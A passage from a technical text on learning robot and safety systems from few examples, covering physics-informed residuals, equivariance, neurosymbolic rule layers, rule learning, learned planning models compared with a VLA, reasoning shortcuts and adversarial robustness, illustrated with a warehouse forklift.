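total error = error on the examples + λ × violation of the equation

The computer can evaluate the second term in situations that nobody has measured, so the equation partly replaces missing data. The weight λ determines how strongly the equation influences training. Training penalises violations of the equation but does not rule them out, so engineers have to check the finished network. If the equation is wrong and λ is large, the network will fit the equation at the expense of the measurements.

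Engineers can also keep a known equation and learn only the residual, which is the difference between its predictions and reality. For the forklift's stopping distance, this gives

d = v²/(2a) + r

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration given by the manufacturer, and r is a learned correction that depends on the load and other conditions. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the equation gives 1 metre. If the truck actually stops in 1.15 metres, the network has to learn only the remaining 15 cm. The equation already accounts for the effect of speed, so the network needs fewer examples than one learning the whole relationship.

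The engineers can also cap the correction at, say, 30 cm, to limit the error a badly trained network can add. But the cap helps only while the equation is roughly right. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the truck needs 2 metres to stop, while the capped model can predict at most 1.3 metres. The engineers could at least notice this error, because the correction would stay at its limit and the truck would keep stopping late.

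### One demonstration for four directions

A symmetry is a change that leaves the task essentially the same. On a level floor, a forklift that can carry a pallet ten metres east should be able to carry one ten metres north in the same way. A policy π that respects this is equivariant, which means that

π(g·s) = g·π(s)

where s is the situation and g is a rotation. If the whole scene turns by 90 degrees, the policy's action turns with it. One demonstration of an eastward move then also covers the corresponding moves to the north, west and south.

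Engineers can build in this symmetry by adding rotated copies of each demonstration to the training data, or by designing the network so that its output always turns with its input. *Eq.Bot* (2025) uses canonicalization, which turns every scene to a standard orientation, applies an ordinary policy, and turns the action back. Its tests on a real robot arm used ten demonstrations for each of three tasks, including stacking two blocks. For a forklift, simply describing the pallet's position relative to the truck, instead of on a map of the building, builds in much of the same symmetry.

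The learning bound shows how much symmetry reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose a policy must choose between two actions in each of 80 situations, so there are 2⁸⁰ possible policies. With the same 1% error rate and 95% confidence as before, the bound requires 5,845 examples. If quarter turns group the 80 situations into 20 sets of four, only 2²⁰ policies remain and the bound falls to 1,686.

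The symmetry does not turn one test into four, though. If it holds exactly, the truck does the same thing in all four directions, so the rotated runs repeat the first and add no evidence. If it does not hold, the rotated runs are different tests, and someone has to run them.

Several experiments have reduced the amount of training data needed. *EfficientFlow* (2025) lists ten earlier studies in which equivariance made robot learning more efficient. Some of the largest reductions appear in *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025), which combines a few demonstrations with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It used two demonstrations for a set of general tasks where the original benchmark supplied 80. For surgical grasping, it used ten instead of 1,000 and cut the training time from 116 hours to 48.

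The surgical system still took 420,000 training steps, so it learned through practice much of what the demonstrations did not teach. The experiment also compared methods by how soon their average success rate rose above zero and stayed there. On two of the general tasks, the new method reached that point in less than half the time the best earlier method took. This shows that learning started sooner, but a robot can pass that point and still fail most of the time. The threefold to fivefold saving in the Toyota study is smaller, but it comes from directly comparing how well the finished policies did their tasks.

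A symmetry can fail when the floor slopes. Suppose the warehouse floor falls by 3 cm per metre towards the east, and the driver records a demonstration going west, uphill. Gravity helps the brakes, so the truck stops from 2 metres per second in about 0.87 metres. A policy that assumes rotational symmetry will brake equally hard, and from the same distance to the mark, when the truck goes east. Downhill, the truck needs about 1.17 metres to stop, so it overshoots the mark by 30 cm.

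Recording more demonstrations will not solve this if the network is strictly equivariant, because it has to treat uphill and downhill moves the same way and can at best compromise between them. The engineers can restore the symmetry by adding the direction of the slope to the inputs, since turning the scene and the slope together leaves the physics unchanged. But turning an uphill demonstration together with its slope produces another uphill demonstration, on a floor that slopes in a different direction. It does not show the truck how to brake downhill in the actual warehouse, so the engineers lose most of the saving in demonstrations.

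### Choosing between sources of prior knowledge

One machine can combine these sources. The forklift could use a pre-trained model to recognise pallets, a braking equation with a learned correction, and a Gaussian process to estimate the uncertainty of that correction. Written priors are most useful where an error could injure someone and engineers understand the physics well. Pre-trained models are more useful for tasks such as recognising a damaged pallet, which nobody can describe in an equation.

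| Source | What it needs | What it saves | How its error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Large collections of related data, and demonstrations for fine-tuning or the prompt | Learning to see, grasp and steer from scratch | Odd behaviour in particular scenes, such as failing to start or doing the wrong task |
| Smoothness | A suitable length-scale and variance, and no sudden jumps | Measurements between nearby conditions | True values fall outside the stated intervals too often |
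| Physical equation | A law that holds in the operating conditions | Learning the effects that the law already describes | Errors in a consistent direction when conditions change, or a correction stuck at its limit |
| Symmetry | Changes that leave the task and its physics the same | Separate demonstrations for each equivalent situation | Errors that depend on direction and persist as demonstrations accumulate |

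## Learning with explicit rules and planners

Much of what people know about a dangerous task takes the form of rules. For example, a forklift must brake if a person is in its path, and it cannot pick up a pallet while it is already carrying one. These rules use facts that are either true or false, whereas a neural network produces continuous numbers, so engineers need a way to connect the two. They can penalize the network during training for breaking a rule, add a layer after the network that applies the rule to its outputs, or have a program learn the rules from examples. A planner can then use the rules to work out a sequence of steps.

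### Rules as penalties in training

One common penalty is the semantic loss. Suppose a network gives a probability pᵢ to each of several yes-or-no facts, and a rule α allows some combinations of those facts and forbids the others. The penalty is

L(α, p) = −ln Σₓ Πᵢ pᵢ^(xᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − xᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination x that satisfies α, and xᵢ is 1 if fact i is true in that combination and 0 otherwise. If the facts are independent, each term is the probability of one combination, so the sum is the probability that the rule holds. As in a physics-informed network, training adds this penalty to the usual error, and engineers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

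For example, one rule might be that the truck must brake if a person is in its path. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.3 that a person is there and 0.2 that the truck should brake. The rule is broken only if a person is there and the truck does not brake, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.76, and the penalty is −ln 0.76, or about 0.27.

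Training can reduce this penalty in two ways. Raising the probability of braking to 0.9 brings it down to 0.030. Lowering the probability of a person to 0.03 brings it down to 0.024, which is slightly better by the formula and much worse for the person. Only labelled images of people can prevent this, and a small set of demonstrations may contain none. (This is a simple case of a reasoning shortcut, a wrong reading of the symbols that still satisfies the rules.)

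In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) tried a related penalty on a small network trained to detect cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from MRI scans of only 19 patients. They wrote clinical rules in DL2, which converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it does not. They also used clinical knowledge to choose which measurements the network received, and trained it on inputs altered to provoke violations of the rules.

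Choosing the measurements consistently worked better than the standard approach of computing many numerical features from the image. The penalty and the altered inputs added only small gains, which varied greatly between folds (the parts of the data that take turns as the test set). Such variation is hard to avoid with 19 patients. If there were five folds, each would hold three or four patients, so one patient would change that fold's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. The small gains could therefore be due to chance.

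The choice of measurements had the more dependable effect, which makes sense because removing an input eliminates every candidate function that depends on it, while a penalty only makes some candidates less likely to be learned. A penalty also applies only during training, so the finished network can still break the rule.

### Rules as a layer over the network

A reasoning layer stays in place after training. DeepProbLog, an early system of this kind, passes a network's outputs to a logic program that handles probabilities. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.2 that a pallet has a cracked board and 0.1 that its load is leaning, and an engineer has written a rule to refuse pallets with either fault. If the two faults are independent, the program calculates the probability of refusal as 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

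If an expert labelled this pallet "refuse", training should raise the 0.28. The calculation is differentiable, so the computer can work out how much to adjust each of the two underlying probabilities. The expert needs to label only the decision, not every sign on every pallet. In use, the decision always follows from the facts the network supplies, although those facts may be wrong.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, applied this design to robot safety with a system called NEUPRO. Experts write the rules, and the system learns to recognise the facts that the rules mention. A pre-trained detector first finds the relevant objects in an image. A small network then gives each fact a truth value between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "the robot is holding scissors" and 0.8 for "the scissors are close to a person". The reasoning layer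 multiplies values joined by "and", so this scene scores 0.72 for being unsafe. It replaces a value x by 1 − x for "not", and combines values joined by "or" with a smooth version of the maximum:

softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ ln Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/γ)

where γ controls the smoothness. When γ is small, the result is close to the largest of the values.

Suppose there are three places in a forklift's path where a person might be standing, each with a value of 0.3. The maximum is 0.3, but if the three are independent, the probability that at least one person is there is about 0.66. Engineers who set a braking threshold on the smooth maximum would have to allow for this difference.

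Ye and colleagues collected real-robot images of seven kinds of hazard, including holding a hard object above a laptop and pointing something at a person. NEUPRO's accuracy on each task ranged from 92% to 100%, while an ordinary classifier trained separately for each task ranged from 79% to 98%. The largest gap was on a task of judging whether objects were near each other, where NEUPRO scored 99% and the classifier 79%.

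Ye and colleagues also compared NEUPRO with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. On all seven tasks together, NEUPRO scored 92%, while the better of the two models, Qwen3.5, scored 55% with or without the rules in its prompt. This comparison is less informative because both models were small and they did not train either one on the new images.

One test shows the value of a stated rule. Holding a hard object such as a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a soft one such as a towel there is safe. NEUPRO classified every such scene correctly. Qwen3.5 classified 96% of the soft-object scenes correctly but none of the hard-object scenes, which means it called almost everything safe. With the rules in its prompt, its accuracy rose to 36% on hard objects but fell to 76% on soft ones.

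The perfect scores come from small test sets. For example, Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO's recognition of individual facts on five images per fact, and five independent images without an error rule out only error rates above about 45%. The system also cannot detect a hazard that its rules omit. If the detector misses a person, the reasoning layer receives no facts about that person, so no rule about them can apply. Because NEUPRO works from single still images, it cannot determine whether someone is walking towards the robot or away from it.

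Rules about sequences of events are harder to apply. A warehouse might require that, once a person enters an aisle, the truck stays still until the person has left. In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues tested rules like this on artificial sequences of images. They used DeepProbLog for the relations between images and another component to track each rule over time. They compared this system with one that used only neural networks.

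| Rule over time | With rules built in | Neural networks only |
|---|---|---|
| One event must never follow another | 63% | 50% |
| One event must always be followed by another | 71% | 59% |
| A response must come within a given interval | 52% | 50% |

The table gives the share of test sequences that each system classified correctly, and guessing would score 50%. Lorello and colleagues supplied the correct rules, 800 training sequences and labels for every stage of the reasoning, but on the hardest rule the system did little better than guessing. They attribute this to severe overfitting in the component that tracks the rule over time. A system given the correct rule can therefore still make wrong decisions, even when it trains on far more than a few examples.

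### Learning the rules from examples

Sometimes nobody can write down all the rules. Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for rules that explain a set of examples. The program receives background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It looks for a set of rules H such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". For runway safety, the positive examples are dangerous situations and the negative ones are routine traffic.

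ILP programs usually limit the length of a rule, which reduces the number of examples needed. In the earlier pallet example, a rule could use any combination of twenty warning signs, which gave about a million candidates and required 1,686 labelled pallets. If a rule may use at most three signs, there are only 1,351 candidates and 1,021 labelled pallets are needed. This reduction helps only if the right rule uses no more than three signs.

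World2Rules, the system that Wang and colleagues built for airport safety, has to extract its facts from messy sources. A language model reads each incident report and lists the aircraft, vehicles and runways involved and the relations between them. A vision-language model does the same for images of routine traffic. Both can make mistakes, so the system checks the evidence at four points:

1. It checks each set of extracted facts for form and meaning, and discards the source after three failed attempts.
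2. It pairs each incident with a routine scene and discards the pair if no rule can separate them.
3. It adds the remaining pairs to a collection one at a time, and keeps each addition only if some set of rules still classifies the whole collection perfectly. It can drop individual examples from a pair to achieve this.
4. It deletes any rule that explains less than a fifth as many incidents as the most widely supported rule.

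Wang and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most dangerous cases and raises few false alarms. World2Rules scored 23.6% higher than a purely neural system and 43.2% higher than a version that ran the rule learner once without the repeated checks. These figures imply that the unchecked version did worse than the neural system, so rule learning helped only with the checks. Sparse records of dangerous cases limit how precisely such gains can be measured.

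The fourth check could be unsafe. If the best-supported rule explains 100 incidents, the system deletes every rule that explains fewer than 20. Some of those rules will come from errors in the extracted facts, but others may describe a rare and deadly situation, and the number of incidents doesn't show which are which. An expert could review the deleted rules, since they are short and readable. The third check also risks discarding good information, because it assumes that evidence already accepted is more reliable than new evidence. An early mistake can therefore cause the system to reject correct reports later.

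Experts also set the vocabulary in advance. If the vocabulary has no term for a closed taxiway, World2Rules cannot learn a rule about closed taxiways, however many reports mention them.

### From demonstrations to a planning model

The rules in World2Rules classify situations, but a robot also needs rules about what its actions do. A planning model provides these as a list of operators. Each operator is an action the robot can take, with the conditions for starting it and the changes it makes. Lorang and colleagues learn both the planning model and the movements for carrying out its actions from the same demonstrations.

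Each demonstration shows one skill, such as loading a pallet, with a picture of the scene before and after. A person labels the skill and compares the pictures with those from earlier demonstrations to decide which show the same situation. The demonstrations form a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are skills that lead from one situation to another. A program simplifies the graph by merging points that allow the same skills, if those skills lead to equivalent situations.

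A solver then searches for the simplest planning model that reproduces the graph exactly. The points in the graph have no descriptions, so the solver has to construct both the facts that distinguish them and the rules for changing those facts. It names the facts p₁, p₂ and so on, and a person interprets them afterwards. For a simulated forklift with two pallets and two places, Lorang and colleagues obtained the following operators.

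| Operator | Conditions | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move from place B to place A | The truck is at B, and A is free | The truck is at A, and B is free |
| Load a pallet at a place | The forks are empty, and the truck and the pallet are both there | The pallet is on the forks |
| Unload a pallet at a place | The truck is there with the pallet on its forks | The pallet is at that place, and the forks are empty |

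An engineer can check these rules by reading them. "Free" here refers only to the truck, because loading and unloading do not change it. The unloading rule does not require the place to be clear of other pallets, so a planner could have the truck unload a second pallet where one already stands. That may be acceptable in the simulation, but the rule would need an extra condition for a warehouse with one marked place per pallet.

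The method assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors. Under the rules in the table, a complete graph for two pallets and two places has 16 situations and 32 transitions. Three pallets and five places give 1,000 situations, far too many to match by hand. However, the rules apply to any number of pallets and places, so people only have to complete the graph for a small case. Lorang and colleagues used the rules in this way to plan for more pallets and storage zones.

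A mistake in matching can create a false rule. If someone treats an empty mark and a mark with a broken pallet on it as the same situation, the model will allow unloading in both. Lorang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the solver coped well with missing or incorrect parts of a graph. Even with a perfect graph, the simplest model omits any condition that the demonstrations never varied. For example, if every pallet in the demonstrations was light, the model will contain no weight limit.

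Once the model is ready, a user specifies the starting situation and the goal, and an ordinary planning program finds a sequence of operators. Each operator has its own small policy, trained only on the relevant parts of the demonstrations. Another learned function determines when that policy has finished and the next one can begin.

Much of the reduction in examples comes from filtering each policy's inputs. The planning model shows which objects an operator changes, and the policy for that operator receives only the positions of those objects, measured relative to the forks or gripper. In a warehouse with 40 pallets, each described by six numbers for position and orientation, the filter could reduce 240 inputs to six. The policy then cannot learn a false connection between its steering and an unrelated pallet elsewhere in the building.

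The same filter would remove people from the loading policy's input, because loading a pallet does not change the state of a person standing nearby. More demonstrations would not help, even if they showed the driver stopping for pedestrians, because the filter would still remove the pedestrians. A forklift built this way needs a separate mechanism that detects people and stops the vehicle.

In the forklift tests, the method did no better than ordinary imitation learning at loading and unloading a single pallet, because there was nothing to plan and only one object to consider. It did better than the ordinary approach on longer tasks, such as storing several pallets. Even with 500 complete demonstrations, the ordinary methods failed at the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one.

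Lorang and colleagues report that all their system's failures came from skills that did not achieve their intended effect, and none from planning. A plan succeeds only if its skills do, so if moving a pallet takes three skills and the truck may misplace only one pallet in 100, each skill can fail at most about once in 300 attempts. The simulation made the skills easier to learn because it supplied the position of every object and a script generated the demonstrations. The team also found that demonstrations recorded too fast reduced precision, which could be a problem when experienced drivers provide them.

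### A direct comparison with a VLA

In *The Price Is Not Right*, the same research group (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) later compared this method with π0, the pre-trained VLA described earlier, on the Towers of Hanoi. The task used a simulated robot arm and numbered blocks instead of discs. They fine-tuned two versions of π0. One received only the command to play the game, while the other received a correct instruction for each step, as if from a perfect planner.

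The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block, with no complete games. Each VLA learned from 300 episodes, half of them full three-block games. A full game takes seven moves, so those 150 games alone contained about 1,050 moves, 21 times as many as the neurosymbolic system's demonstrations.

| | Neurosymbolic system | VLA without a planner | VLA with perfect plans |
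|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success, three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success, four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours 26 minutes | 39 hours 42 minutes |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

None of the systems had trained on four-block games. Fine-tuning the VLA without a planner took about 80 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system, even without counting π0's original training. In use, the VLA used about 8 kJ per attempt at the three-block game, while the neurosymbolic system used 0.83 kJ. For a company with many sites, training that uses less energy makes it easier to teach each truck locally.

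Much of the difference on three blocks may come from how precisely the systems moved. If moves succeed independently, a system with a 99% success rate per move has a 93% chance of completing all seven, and one with an 87% rate has a 38% chance. These figures are close to the actual results of 95% and 34%. Duggan and colleagues attribute the VLA's failures mainly to poor execution, such as repeatedly missing a target position, and less to choosing the wrong order of moves.

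Planning mattered more with four blocks. The solution takes 15 moves, and an 87% success rate on each would give about a 12% chance of completing all of them. Both VLAs scored zero, apparently because they repeated the movements of the three-block game. The version with perfect plans did this even when instructed to put the first block elsewhere. The neurosymbolic system could plan a new sequence from the same rules, although its success rate also fell as the number of moves grew.

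The comparison is limited to simulation and one family of VLA. The fine-tuning software also applied a transformation meant for absolute positions to recordings that already contained relative movements. Duggan and colleagues kept this default setting. They say that turning it off did not change the overall pattern, but they do not give the results.

The failure of the VLA with perfect plans is another reason for caution. It did worse on single moves than the version with no plan, although the original work on π0 found that breaking a task into steps helped. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the variety of situations within each type of command made the movements less precise. A different fine-tuning procedure might have produced a much stronger competitor.

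The neurosymbolic system also had help that the VLAs did not. It used a separately trained object detector to estimate each block's position, which may explain much of its precision. Its demonstrations came with labels showing which stacking moves were possible, so the graph already contained the information about block sizes that the VLAs had to infer from images. This is a legitimate use of prior knowledge, but the experiment therefore compared systems that differed in both information and design. Giving the detector's output to a VLA would show how much of the gap came from perception.

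The choice of task also favoured the neurosymbolic system. The Towers of Hanoi consists almost entirely of a few exact rules and has a small number of clearly different situations. Moving pallets between marked places is similar, but judging whether a load looks unstable is not.

The paper describes the reported percentages as averages over 50 episodes, but 95% of 50 is 47.5 and 59.6% of 50 is 29.8, and neither is a whole number of episodes. Some figures must come from a different number of runs or a different scoring method, so exact confidence intervals cannot be calculated. The gaps of 61 and 78 percentage points are too large for this discrepancy to reverse the result.

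### Structure or scale

Researchers who favour larger models can reply that the planners in this comparison are out of date. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules of the puzzle and pictures of the starting and finishing positions. It produced an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the other 16%, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since, so its error rate is a poor guide to how well a general model can plan in late 2026. However, a better planner would not have made the VLA succeed in this experiment, because it failed even with perfect plans.

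A stronger reply is that a robot has solved the puzzle without anyone writing or labelling its rules. In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on short sequences of play with four discs. Their world model learns to predict how a scene will change. It converts camera images into a limited set of representative states, chosen so that the robot's controller can reliably move from one to another. It then searches for the shortest path through these states to the goal.

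The arm completed the whole puzzle in all 18 trials, three for each of six test cases. Two large pre-trained models trained on similar play got 3% and 5% of the way through on average. Even with complete demonstrations of the same six cases, they got only 23% and 76% of the way. As with the model forklift, 18 straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 15%. In a larger set of simulated tests with varied starting positions, the success rate was about 90% with the best settings.

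This result supports both sides. Nobody had to label skills or match pictures, which removes much of the human work that Lorang and colleagues' method requires. But the system still plans by searching through separate states, much as a symbolic planner does, and the large models without such a search did badly. The data also reflected the puzzle's rules, because a symbolic planner had chosen the moves during play and made only legal ones. Xu and colleagues had the search reject transitions that the robot had never seen, so the search had little opportunity to consider illegal moves.

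Other work keeps the VLA and adds some structure to it. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed grammar to split an instruction into steps such as "pick" and "place", and gives the VLA one step at a time. A learned classifier judges when each step is finished, but the system can leave a "pick" step only if the gripper is closed and an object is holding its fingers apart. Similarly, a forklift could use a weight sensor to confirm that a pallet is on the forks before driving away.

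With five demonstrations per task, this system averaged 76.5% on the LIBERO simulated tasks, compared with 71.2% for the VLA it was built on. On the group of longer tasks, it scored 42.0%, compared with 29.3%. On a real robot, success rose from 40% to 60%. The system also learned from its own successful attempts, which may explain some of the improvement.

A better pre-trained model can bring similar gains. Nguyen and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on π0, with about five demonstrations per task and no planner, and it averaged 77.6% on LIBERO. The two studies used different models and procedures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that structure and pre-training can partly substitute for each other.

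The steps for moving pallets with the forklift are few and easy to state, so a planner suits them well. The forklift still needs a pre-trained model to recognise damaged pallets.

An explicit planning model also lets engineers check every situation it can represent, which a VLA does not. In the two-pallet example, a computer can go through all 16 situations and confirm that no plan loads a second pallet while the truck is carrying one. This check needs no trials, but it covers only the model, and the real truck could still make the mistake if its sensors wrongly reported empty forks. The world model of Xu and colleagues also has a limited number of states, but each is a list of numbers with no stated meaning, so an engineer could not use them to express the same rule.

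No such check can cover contact with people, because the planning model does not include them. Engineers could add a rule that the truck may move only if its path is clear, but the planner checks its conditions before a skill begins, so it would miss a person who steps into the aisle a second later.

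## How a few examples can mislead the learner

A system with explicit rules works as intended only if the network gives each symbol the right meaning, the rules are true, and the examples are sound. A small data set offers little protection against errors in any of these. The network can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol and still fit every label, a false rule can outweigh the few cases that contradict it, and one bad demonstration can noticeably change what the system learns.

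### Reasoning shortcuts

Experts usually label the decision and leave the symbols behind it unlabelled, which makes reasoning shortcuts possible. Let g be the true symbols in a scene, such as whether there is a person and whether a light is red, and let β be the rule that turns symbols into a decision. The network reads the scene as α(g), which may differ from g. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a reading α that is wrong for at least one combination of symbols but still satisfies

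β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Every decision comes out right, so the training error is as low as it would be with the correct reading.

The smallest example uses the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose an aisle lamp has a switch at each end of the aisle and is on when exactly one switch is up. A network classifies a photograph of each switch as "up" or "down", and the only label is whether the lamp is on. If the same recogniser handles both photographs, it can assign "up" and "down" to the two switch positions in four ways.

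| Reading of a switch | Predicted lamp, one switch up | Predicted lamp, both up or both down | Fits every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | On | Off | Yes |
| Inverted | On | Off | Yes |
| Always "up" | Off | Off | No |
| Always "down" | Off | Off | No |

A single photograph labelled "up" is enough to distinguish the correct reading from the inverted one, whereas adding more photographs with lamp labels does not help. The ambiguity is much greater if one network processes both photographs together, because it could then learn any of 256 readings. Sixteen of these fit the labels, and 15 of those 16 are wrong.

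The inverted reading is harmless while only the lamp matters, but it becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols. For example, suppose a truck must stop for a person or a red light. Three of the four combinations of these two facts require stopping. The network can mistake any of these three for any other and still match the labels, so 3³ = 27 readings fit. One of them reports a red light whenever there is a person or a red light, and never reports a person, yet the truck still stops every time it should.

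Suppose the warehouse adds a rule that, during a fire alarm, a truck may pass a red light if nobody is in its path. When the truck meets a person, the network outputs "red light" and "no person", so the truck drives on. Marconato and colleagues describe the same failure in a car that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. They also note that a shortcut corrupts explanations and formal checks. When the truck stopped for a person, its log would give a red light as the reason. A program that verified the rule "always stop for a person" would rely on the network's own symbol for a person, so a passed check would be little evidence that the truck stops for people.

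Trained systems have taken shortcuts on many benchmarks, including driving tasks. The sign of a shortcut is that the system makes accurate decisions despite inaccurate symbols. Engineers can measure this gap only if someone has labelled the symbols in some test images.

### When shortcuts disappear

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rule, the combinations of symbols in the training data, the training objective and the readings the network can learn. According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts disappear if no wrong one-to-one or many-to-one reading fits the labels. A system that fits the labels perfectly, with unlimited data, has then learned the right symbols. This result assumes that each scene has definite symbols, that each combination of symbols leads to one decision, and that dividing probability between combinations that lead to different decisions lowers the system's confidence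 in its answer.

In a toy example from their overview, the training data are two pairs of handwritten digits, 4 and 5 labelled with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 labelled with the sum 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If each digit may take any value from 0 to 9, further labels narrow the possibilities as follows.

| Labels | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
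| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The sums of these pairs and of two more (5 and 5, 5 and 3) | 1 |

Giving the learner the products as well as the sums still leaves three wrong readings, because swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both pairs changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues say that only the correct reading remains. Shortcuts are easy to overlook even with four digits, so a mechanical check is worthwhile. The program countrss estimates the number of shortcuts before any training by turning the question into a logical formula. It assumes that the network processes each object separately.

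Even when no shortcut exists, the symbols can be less accurate than the decisions. Suppose one recogniser reads k inputs, and the rule gives a different decision for each symbol when that symbol appears in every position. Adding two bits meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ, but exclusive-or does not because it gives 0 in both cases. When the condition holds, the known guarantee limits the symbol error to roughly the k-th root of the decision error. With two inputs and a decision error of 1%, the limit is around 10%, ignoring a constant factor. Reducing this limit tenfold takes about 100 times as many examples.

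### Remedies and their cost

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, and simple tasks need very few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave a network labelled examples of each symbol. The network turns every image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each symbol to get that symbol's prototype. It then assigns a new image to the symbol with the nearest prototype, much as the endoscopy classifier does. Training also pushes the network's decisions to agree with the rules. With one labelled example per symbol, the F1 score for the symbols rose from 4% to 96% on pairs of digits and from 25% to 94% on scenes of coloured shapes.

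Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, simplified the training. A solver first lists combinations of symbols that would explain the labels. If two digits sum to 10, for example, there are nine possible pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Training then favours the pairs whose digits look most like the labelled examples. With one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies of it, the method read digits with 96% accuracy on the digit pairs and 99% on small Sudoku boards, compared with 27% and 32% for a method that searched the possible combinations without labelled images. Engineers do not need to design a new penalty for each task, and each pass through the data took up to 50% less time than with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method.

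The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of one symbol form a cluster. Handwritten digits suit this assumption because most 4s look alike, but a single photograph of a standing worker may be a poor guide to recognising someone crouching behind a pallet. BDD-OIA, a driving benchmark of dashcam images, is harder than digits. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tried on it, including symbol labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut. In the worst case, removing all shortcuts requires labels for every combination of symbols, which is about a million combinations for the twenty warning signs on a pallet.

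Training on several tasks at once needs no symbol labels, but it does need labels for every task. If the truck must also sound its horn whenever it detects a person, only four of the 27 readings that fit the stopping rule remain. All four identify people correctly, which matters most for safety, and they differ only in whether they report a red light when a person is also present. The published successes of this approach are on arithmetic with digits, though, so its effect on real driving images is unknown.

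Ensembles do not remove the shortcuts, but they show which symbols are ambiguous. A method called bears trains several recognisers that all fit the labels and encourages them to differ. If some detect a person where others detect a red light, the system's predictions for both symbols become uncertain, and engineers know which images to send for labelling. The main drawback is having to train several networks, though five to ten are enough in practice.

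The recognisers can all agree on symbols that are wrong. In the lamp example, if five ordinary recognisers each learned independently and were equally likely to learn the correct or the inverted reading, all five would agree one time in 16, and ten would agree one time in 512. If a common pre-trained model made them all favour the inverted reading, they would agree far more often.

A single network cannot always express the same uncertainty as an ensemble. Suppose the lamp is on, which means exactly one of the two switches is up. If the network gives each switch an independent 50% chance of being up, it assigns a 25% chance to both being up and 25% to both being down, although neither is possible. An ensemble avoids this because each member predicts a combination with exactly one switch up.

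### Adversarial inputs

A shortcut may also make a system easier to attack. An adversarial input is altered to make a system fail, often by slightly changing many pixels of an image. Richards, Yaros and colleagues tested whether explicit rules protect against such inputs in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025). They compared purely neural systems with systems that used the same kind of network for perception and rules for the final answer. The attacker knew everything about each system, including any rules.

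In the table, attack success is the share of a system's accuracy that the attack removed. The ranges cover versions that considered different numbers of possible explanations for each answer.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, with rules | Attack success, neural | Attack success, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 98% | 98% | 18% | 7% |
| Add five digits | 28% | 96–97% | 99% | 10–11% |
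| Count the 3s and 4s in five images | 98% | 98–99% | 31% | 7–9% |
| Recognise animals and vehicles | 77% | 71–72% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 81–85% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86% | 85–88% | 66% | 81–87% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 73% | 73% | 71% | 97–99% |

Rules helped when the task was exact arithmetic or counting. The three-digit sums and the counting task are the most informative, because both kinds of system were about equally accurate before the attack. The five-digit result looks more dramatic, but the neural system had barely learned that task. Rules gave no useful protection for animals and vehicles, and they made the leaf and speech systems easier to attack. (The attacks differed in strength between tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

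The task with the dots, known as Pathfinder, shows how a network can learn a shortcut. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between neighbouring pixels, and the rules would then work out whether a path existed. Richards and colleagues plotted these symbols and found that the network used the same small region in every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer, so its symbols had little to do with the lines in the picture. Accuracy did not reveal the shortcut, but it fell to 2% or less under attack, compared with about 21% for the neural system.

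A plausible explanation is that the attacker had to flip only one symbol. The experiment did not test this, though it could have done so by attacking a version trained to mark the real lines. The leaf and speech systems also became more vulnerable, and the paper reports no shortcut in either, so shortcuts are probably not the only cause.

### Wrong or incomplete rules

In the animals-and-vehicles task, the rules described each class by eleven attributes, and an aeroplane had to have both wings and wheels. That is true of aeroplanes, but one in flight may have its wheels retracted, and the rule then pushes the network to predict wheels that are not visible in the image.

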